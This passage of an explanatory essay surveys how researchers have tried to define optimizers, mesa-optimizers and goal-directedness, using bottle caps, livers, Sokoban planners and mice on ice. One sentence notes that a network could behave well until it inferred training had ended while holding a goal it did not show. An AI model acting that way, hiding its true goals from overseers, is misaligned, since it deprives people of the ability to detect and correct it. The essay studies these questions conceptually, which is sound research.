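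Hubinger and colleagues partly anticipated this in a footnote. They wrote that they were ultimately worried about optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective. They assumed that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but thought it unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. The key-seeking network is decent evidence that search isn't necessary, at least for simple objectives.

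The commenter who raised the tree example also questioned whether a mesa-objective predicts behavior in new situations any better than a behavioural objective does. A planner may rely on a learned model of the world that is accurate only in familiar settings. In unfamiliar ones, it could pursue its mesa-objective so badly that knowing the objective would barely help us predict its behavior. One of the paper's authors replied that we can foresee this failure by looking inside the system. If we know that it evaluates plans with a learned model, we can expect it to go wrong where the model does. This is a good argument for studying mechanisms, and it applies equally to systems that aren't optimizers.

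The same exchange discussed a DQN (deep Q-network) agent, which estimates the future score it would get from each available action and takes the action with the highest estimate. The commenter saw no active search in this, while the author thought it might be rudimentary optimization but admitted to being confused about it. The agent is hard to classify because an image classifier also scores each possible label and outputs the label with the highest score. If picking the largest of a few numbers counts as search, the classifier seems to be an optimizer after all.

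Gradient descent is supposed to be a clear example of an optimizer, but it fits the definition only if we read "search" loosely. In its basic form, it computes the slope at its current position and takes a step, without comparing candidates. It also has no objective until somebody supplies one, so one critic concluded that it fits the definition only when combined with a fixed objective. By the same reasoning, the critic held that the language model GPT-4 isn't a mesa-optimizer, because what it optimizes depends on the prompt. Another commenter thought that anything searching for a way to accomplish an objective is an optimizer while it does so. Hubinger's answer about Go seems closer to this second view.

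Evolution fits the definition even less well. The paper uses it as an example of a base optimizer, with human brains as the mesa-optimizers, though Hubinger and colleagues warned that the analogy would not survive intense scrutiny. *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes* checks evolution against the paper's definition. In a chess program, we can find the rule for what counts as checkmate and change it. Nothing in nature stores reproductive success in that way, and the closest we could come to changing it is to alter the environment so that different genes spread. So either evolution isn't an optimizer, or an optimizer's objective doesn't have to be explicit.

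### Harmless searches

Other critics objected that the definition includes harmless searches. Researchers found that simplified versions of the *transformer*, the type of network used in modern language models, can learn to perform gradient descent on example problems in their input. Suppose such a network has to predict *y* from *x* by finding a number *w* that makes *wx* close to *y*. Each step of gradient descent changes *w* in proportion to *x*(*y* − *wx*) to reduce the squared error. Some people called this mesa-optimization because the network was running an optimization algorithm.

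One critic answered that the network contains a formula for this particular step and nothing that could compute the step for a different objective. To reduce the absolute error instead, the step would have to depend on the sign of *y* − *wx* but not its size, and the network has no way to switch to that objective. The critic argued that unless we require an optimizer to be able to change its objective, we can say that any program optimizes some function, which is how the bottle cap got its trivial objective. A defender of the broader usage found this sensible but asked how much of a circuit we can change before we have built a new circuit rather than given the old one a new objective. Nobody in the discussion had a clear cutoff.

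Another critic thought the paper slid from optimization algorithms in general to ones that would take over the world if they could. Programs that predict protein structures use simulated annealing, a common search method, and do no harm. A language model might also run a small search as one step in processing a sentence. But Hubinger and colleagues were particularly concerned about optimizers whose objectives and procedures generalize to the real world. They also defined the mesa-objective as the standard for choosing between a network's possible outputs, so a network that runs a small search in an intermediate step wouldn't necessarily have a mesa-objective. The complaint is still useful to developers, who would need to know what a network searches over and what it does with the result.

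### Looking for search in trained networks

The definition was also hard to apply. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought it would be hard to tell whether a given network was a mesa-optimizer, because people could see so little of what networks do and because "optimizer" had no general and precise definition. When Filan asked in 2021 how often trained networks are mesa-optimizers, Hubinger said he had no idea, though he guessed that most weren't. The closest example he knew of was RL², an OpenAI system trained in many environments until it could work out how to act in each new one as it went along. But nobody could look inside it and confirm that it was searching.

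The 2025 experiments by Bush and colleagues gave much better evidence on this point, since the plans they found inside the Sokoban-playing network appear to come from a search and helped determine its actions. The requirement of an explicit objective is harder to check. The classifiers detected planned pushes rather than a score for comparing routes, and a network could reject blocked routes without ranking all the others by a single standard. The evidence clearly shows that the network plans. It is an optimizer in the 2019 sense if whatever makes it choose one route over another counts as an explicitly represented objective.

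The method also depended on knowing what to look for. A Sokoban plan consists of pushes in four directions on a small grid, so the researchers could train classifiers to detect those pushes. A developer who suspects that a language model is planning toward some unknown end wouldn't know what to train classifiers to detect. The researchers also had to run the network to record its activations. That is harmless in a box-pushing puzzle, but Filan had hoped a definition would let developers avoid running the network.

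## From 2020: definitions based on robustness and adaptation

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (June 2020) defined optimization by the behavior of a whole physical system, whereas the 2019 paper located the optimizer inside the network. Flint called a system an *optimizing system* if it tends to move to a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, and still does so after a disturbance.

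One of his examples is a team of builders shut in a chamber with their materials and a blueprint. If someone sneaks in at night and removes some walls, the builders put them back, and the chamber still ends up containing the house shown in the blueprint. Flint treated everything in the chamber as one system and didn't try to divide it into a part that optimizes and a part that gets optimized.

### The square-root program

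His simplest example is a program that finds √2 by running gradient descent on (*x*² − 2)², which is lowest when *x*² = 2. The program starts with an estimate of 1 and repeatedly subtracts a thousandth of the slope, 4*x*(*x*² − 2). The slope at 1 is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004, and the estimates gradually rise toward 1.41421.

Suppose someone pauses the program and overwrites the estimate with 3. The slope there is 84, so the next estimate is 2.916, and the estimates then fall toward 1.41421. The program takes a different route but gives the same answer if it has time to finish. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone overwrote a variable they were using.

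Flint took the basin to be every number that the variable can hold, which is too broad. If we overwrite the estimate with −1, the program settles on −√2, where the function has the same minimum value. If we use 30, the slope is 107,760, and the estimates swing further and further away. With Flint's step size, positive numbers up to about 15.8 lead back to √2. Flint expected every basin to have an edge, so this doesn't undermine the definition, but finding the edge takes some work even for a program of a few lines.

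A ball in a valley also qualifies, since it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes. With a robot added to get the ball to the bottom, the system can also cope with a barrier across the slope, which Flint counted as a stronger degree of optimization. Billiard balls in motion don't qualify, in his view, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest.

### The capped bottle and the liver

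Flint then applied the definition to Filan's two examples. The capped bottle doesn't meet it, for two reasons. The basin and the target set are both the set of states with all the water inside, so nothing moves from a larger set into a smaller one. And a water molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. Flint considered the second reason a restatement of the first.

One reader objected that the first reason depends on where Flint drew the basin. Suppose a bottle in a sealed room had a special cap that let water in but not out (a real one would need a power supply). Molecules outside the bottle would bounce around until they hit the cap, and eventually all the water would be inside. If the basin contains only states with the water inside, this bottle fails too, even though it collects water from the whole room. If the basin includes the rest of the room, the special bottle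 passes and the ordinary one still fails. The better test is therefore whether escaped water returns.

Another reader imagined a highly capable AI that only wants to keep a chess set in a certain position, and stops caring once somebody disturbs it. Its target set also seems to be the same as its basin, so Flint's definition would exclude it along with the bottle cap, however cleverly it kept people away from the board. A defender of Flint could include those people in the system, which would then move from states where somebody is reaching for a piece to states where nobody is. That seems like a good answer, and it would also distinguish the superintelligent bottle cap from an ordinary one.

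In the liver example, Flint took the system to be a person working to make money, together with the rest of the economy. He counted this as an optimizing system because such a person can get around many obstacles and still end up with a high bank balance. But he rejected the question of whether the liver is the part doing the optimizing. He compared it to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting, or whether the fuel pump is a car's true "engine of locomotion". A car needs its fuel pump to move, but that doesn't mean any single part does the moving.

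Filan replied that a liver clearly is an optimizer, because it does its tasks reliably and helps keep the body's condition stable. He had only denied that it optimizes his income. Flint's test can support this answer if we choose a smaller system, made up of the liver and the blood that flows through it. If we add some ammonia to the blood, the liver turns it into urea and the ammonia level falls back to normal, regardless of Filan's income.

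### Trees and controllers

Flint's longest example is a tree. It grows toward its full size from a seed or a sapling, and if somebody cuts it down at the base, it can sprout a new trunk. He argued that no part of the tree is the optimizer. Natural selection explains how the tree came to exist but doesn't drive this tree's growth, and DNA does nothing without the rest of the cell.

Hubinger and colleagues had used plants as an example of things that merely carry out heuristics. Both views of the tree can be right, since it can regrow without searching through alternatives, but they suggest different things to watch for in AI. Flint thought optimizing systems deserve special attention because they could reshape the world, and a controller made of heuristics might do that as persistently as one that searches.

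Flint's definition is less useful to the developer who wants to check a controller before running it. It applies to a controller together with its surroundings, so the same code can belong to an optimizing system in one place and not in another. A thermostat connected to a heater brings a cold room back to 20°C, but if it is connected to an air conditioner by mistake, it makes the room colder. The square-root program's code contains everything relevant to whether the definition applies, but for a trained controller we would normally have to disturb it or its environment and watch what happens, which means running it.

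The definition also seems to miss optimization that takes only one step. A program could minimize (*x*² − 2)² by setting the slope to zero and solving the equation algebraically. It would solve the same optimization problem without keeping a running estimate that someone could overwrite.

### Objections to Flint's definition

Whether a system passes also depends on how we describe its possible states. Suppose a program turns off ten switches at every step. All 1,024 possible starting arrangements lead to the same final one, so this looks like an optimizing system. Adding ten more switches makes the basin about a thousand times larger without making the program any more impressive. A commenter who raised this problem suggested using the simplest description of the system, but expected the result to depend on each observer's idea of simplicity.

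The choice of target matters just as much. Nudging a billiard ball changes where the balls stop, but they always stop, so the billiard table counts as an optimizing system if the target is "all the balls are at rest". Flint said that a satellite isn't an optimizing system because it doesn't return to its old orbit after a push. A reader pointed out that drag eventually brings satellites down, so a satellite could be an optimizing system whose target is a pile of junk on the ground.

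A later review of *The ground of optimization*, apparently by Vanessa Kosoy, made two broader criticisms. The first was that the definition is not especially new, because it describes what dynamical systems theory calls an *attractor*, a set of states that a system approaches from anywhere in a surrounding region, called the basin. The reviewer argued that requiring the system to recover from disturbances adds nothing, since a disturbed system that is still in the basin will head for the target anyway. Flint had acknowledged the connection, so the reviewer judged the essay mainly by its applications.

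The second criticism was that the definition leaves out learning. According to the review, an agent can steer many possible worlds toward its goal without knowing in advance which one it is in. If we ignore learning and talk only about "optimization risks", we have to include pandemics, because bacteria optimize for infection, and runaway global warming, because it optimizes for higher temperatures. These risks need very different solutions than AI risk does.

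This is a fair complaint about using the definition to identify the risks of AI. Flint did not think that every optimizing system was an agent, and he suggested that a property he called *retargetability* might help distinguish agents from other optimizing systems. A tiny change to a robot's memory can make it carry a vase to a different place, while no tiny change to a ball will make it roll to a different spot in the valley. But we can give a new target to a robot that never learns anything, so retargetability isn't the property the reviewer found missing.

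### Agent or device

Orseau and colleagues had tested their agent-or-device method two years before Flint's essay. A triangle moved around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. The "device" explanation was a table that gives the next move based on the last move and whatever is in front of the triangle. The "agent" explanation was that the triangle wants to reach one of the balloons and takes the best move with some reliability. Each explanation started with a probability of ½. When the triangle ran in circles, the device explanation became much more probable. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, its moves were about 940 times as likely under the agent explanation as under the device explanation.

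The method can favor the agent explanation for a system that does no search. AlphaGo, a Go program, contains a network that can play at a high level by itself, without looking ahead. Orseau and colleagues pointed out that describing it as a device would take a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short.

We can apply their formulas to a bottle cap, though they didn't discuss one. Suppose a cap can either hold or leak, and it holds ten times in a row. The device explanation allows for any rate of holding from 0% to 100%, and averaging over all these rates gives ten holds a probability of 1/11. The agent explanation allows for any degree of reliability in pursuing a goal, and averaging over those also gives 1/11. The explanations tie, so the probability that the cap is an agent stays at ½. To break the tie, we would need to prefer simpler descriptions. We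 would then presumably choose Filan's "rigid object", as he did in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*.

### Systems that would adapt

This tie illustrates a problem that Kenton, Kumar and colleagues noticed with the method in *Discovering Agents* (2022). If a system can only do a few things, describing it in terms of a goal can't save much space. They also objected that the method is based only on what a system actually does, so it might classify a lucky fit as an agent, such as a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe.

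They proposed instead that an agent is a system that would change how it acts if its actions affected the world differently. The rock would do the same thing if the pipe were wider, so they concluded that it isn't an agent. A bottle cap is much like the rock in this respect, so their definition implies that it isn't an agent either, and they would almost certainly agree.

Their main example is a mouse that can go left or right on ice. It has a 75% chance of ending up on the side it chose and a 25% chance of slipping to the other side. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so going right finds it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%, and going left finds it 30% of the time. If someone moves the cheese so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, these probabilities swap. A mouse that learns of the change and wants cheese will start going left.

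Kenton and colleagues formalised this with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first affects the second. The graph includes variables for the rules of the situation, such as how slippery the ice is and how the mouse chooses. A variable is a decision if its rule changes when the rule for some outcome changes, but no longer does so once the decision can't affect anything. The outcome is valuable for its own sake if the decision's rule still changes even when the outcome has no further effects. The mouse's position is only a means to the cheese, because the mouse stops adjusting to the ice if its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese.

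A thermostat isn't an agent by this definition, because it won't adapt if someone changes the heater so that it cools the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues likewise said that the training process in reinforcement learning is an agent, but the finished controller generally isn't, because its way of acting is fixed once training stops.

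This result is awkward for Filan's developer, who was worried about the finished controller. A bottle cap together with its designers would also be an agent, which brings back the question of which part has the goal. A finished controller might still count as an agent if it had learned to explore each new environment, since it could notice that its actions had different effects and adjust, even with its weights fixed. So it matters whether a controller can detect the change, and the developer would probably have to run it in several altered environments to find out.

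### Goal-directedness as a score

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced the yes-or-no question with a score for how well a goal predicts behavior compared with random guessing. Suppose a mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. For each possible level of success at getting cheese, they work out the most random behavior that would achieve it, so as not to assume anything beyond the goal. They then choose the level that best predicts what the mouse does. Here the best prediction is an 80% chance of going toward the cheese, and the score is

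0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln ½ ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum with two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the score measures how unlikely the behavior is to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues noted that one could add a minus sign in such cases.

The bottle cap's score depends on what we think it could have done. If holding is its only option, random guessing predicts it perfectly, and it scores 0. If it can either hold or leak, and it always holds, it scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. The paper doesn't mention bottle caps, so these scores are inferred from its definition. It warns that the score depends heavily on the choice of variables, and that almost any system with fixed behavior gets the maximum score if we measure its goals in terms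 of its own actions.

The score also depends on the size of the target, as Yudkowsky's optimization power does. In a small grid world, MacDermott and colleagues tested controllers that optimally pursued a target region of one to four squares. The score for pursuing that target fell from 37.8 with one square to 18.9 with four, because hitting a larger target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. When they instead searched for the goal that best predicted the behavior, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The controller always went for the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal predicted its moves better than the full target did.

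MacDermott and colleagues also criticized the adaptation test because it can give different answers for essentially the same causal model, depending on whether someone has labelled certain variables as rules. But they acknowledged that their own score only covers situations the system actually encounters, so a network that behaved well until it inferred that training was over could score highly for a goal it didn't have. They suggested that changing the environment, as in the adaptation test, might help tell a system's true goals from ones that only match what it has done so far.

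### Positions in 2025 and 2026

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, concluded that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They imagined replacing the mouse with a "cheese-craving stone" that can't move, so its best possible behavior is the same as random behavior. They accepted that the 2024 score might already handle this case. They then considered a harder case, a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes, and thought its score would depend on how we model its choices. They argued that a score measures how well a system fits someone's model of it, not a property of the system itself.

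The bottle cap's two scores support them on this. Still, some models are better than others, as Dennett argued about stances. A sound cap on an undisturbed bottle can't choose to leak, which is a good reason to prefer the model in which it scores 0.

Rajcic and Søgaard were also skeptical of looking for goals inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then tried to work out from each network's weights which task it had learned. Their classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about planning systems, because the tasks only involved sorting points into two groups. Bush and colleagues had much more success looking for specific plans in the Sokoban network's activations, rather than a general goal in its weights.

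The research group Dovetail still lists the bottle cap as a difficult case in *Defining optimization*. Dovetail wouldn't normally call the cap an optimizer or the capped bottle an optimizing system, but it accepts that simple attractors represent optimizers and considers agents the more interesting kind. Its page *Optimization* describes an optimizing system as one whose state moves up a given ranking, and uses "optimizer" when we can attribute this movement to a particular region. A ball rolling downhill is an optimizing system under this definition if lower positions rank higher. A capped bottle sitting still is not one under a ranking based on how much water is inside, because its state doesn't move up that ranking.

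Another writer is willing to say that the cap does "want" to keep the water in, in a very weak sense. The cap makes that outcome more likely, but its abilities are extremely fragile because it can't screw itself back on. The writer found such a broad category a little frustrating, but used it because people who assume a system is safe because it "isn't actually an optimizer" could overlook one that is very well optimized for something dangerous. This is a good reason to study such systems, but it doesn't require us to say that bottle caps want things.

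Others, like Flint, treat being an optimizer as a matter of degree. One commenter suggested that a system is more like an optimizer the more reliably it reaches the same target from different starting points and despite obstacles. By this standard, AlphaGo ranks high because it plays to win from almost any position. A language model that has only learned to continue text ranks lower because a different prompt can lead to a completely different outcome. An ordinary bottle cap would rank near the bottom, though its exact position would depend on which obstacles we tried.
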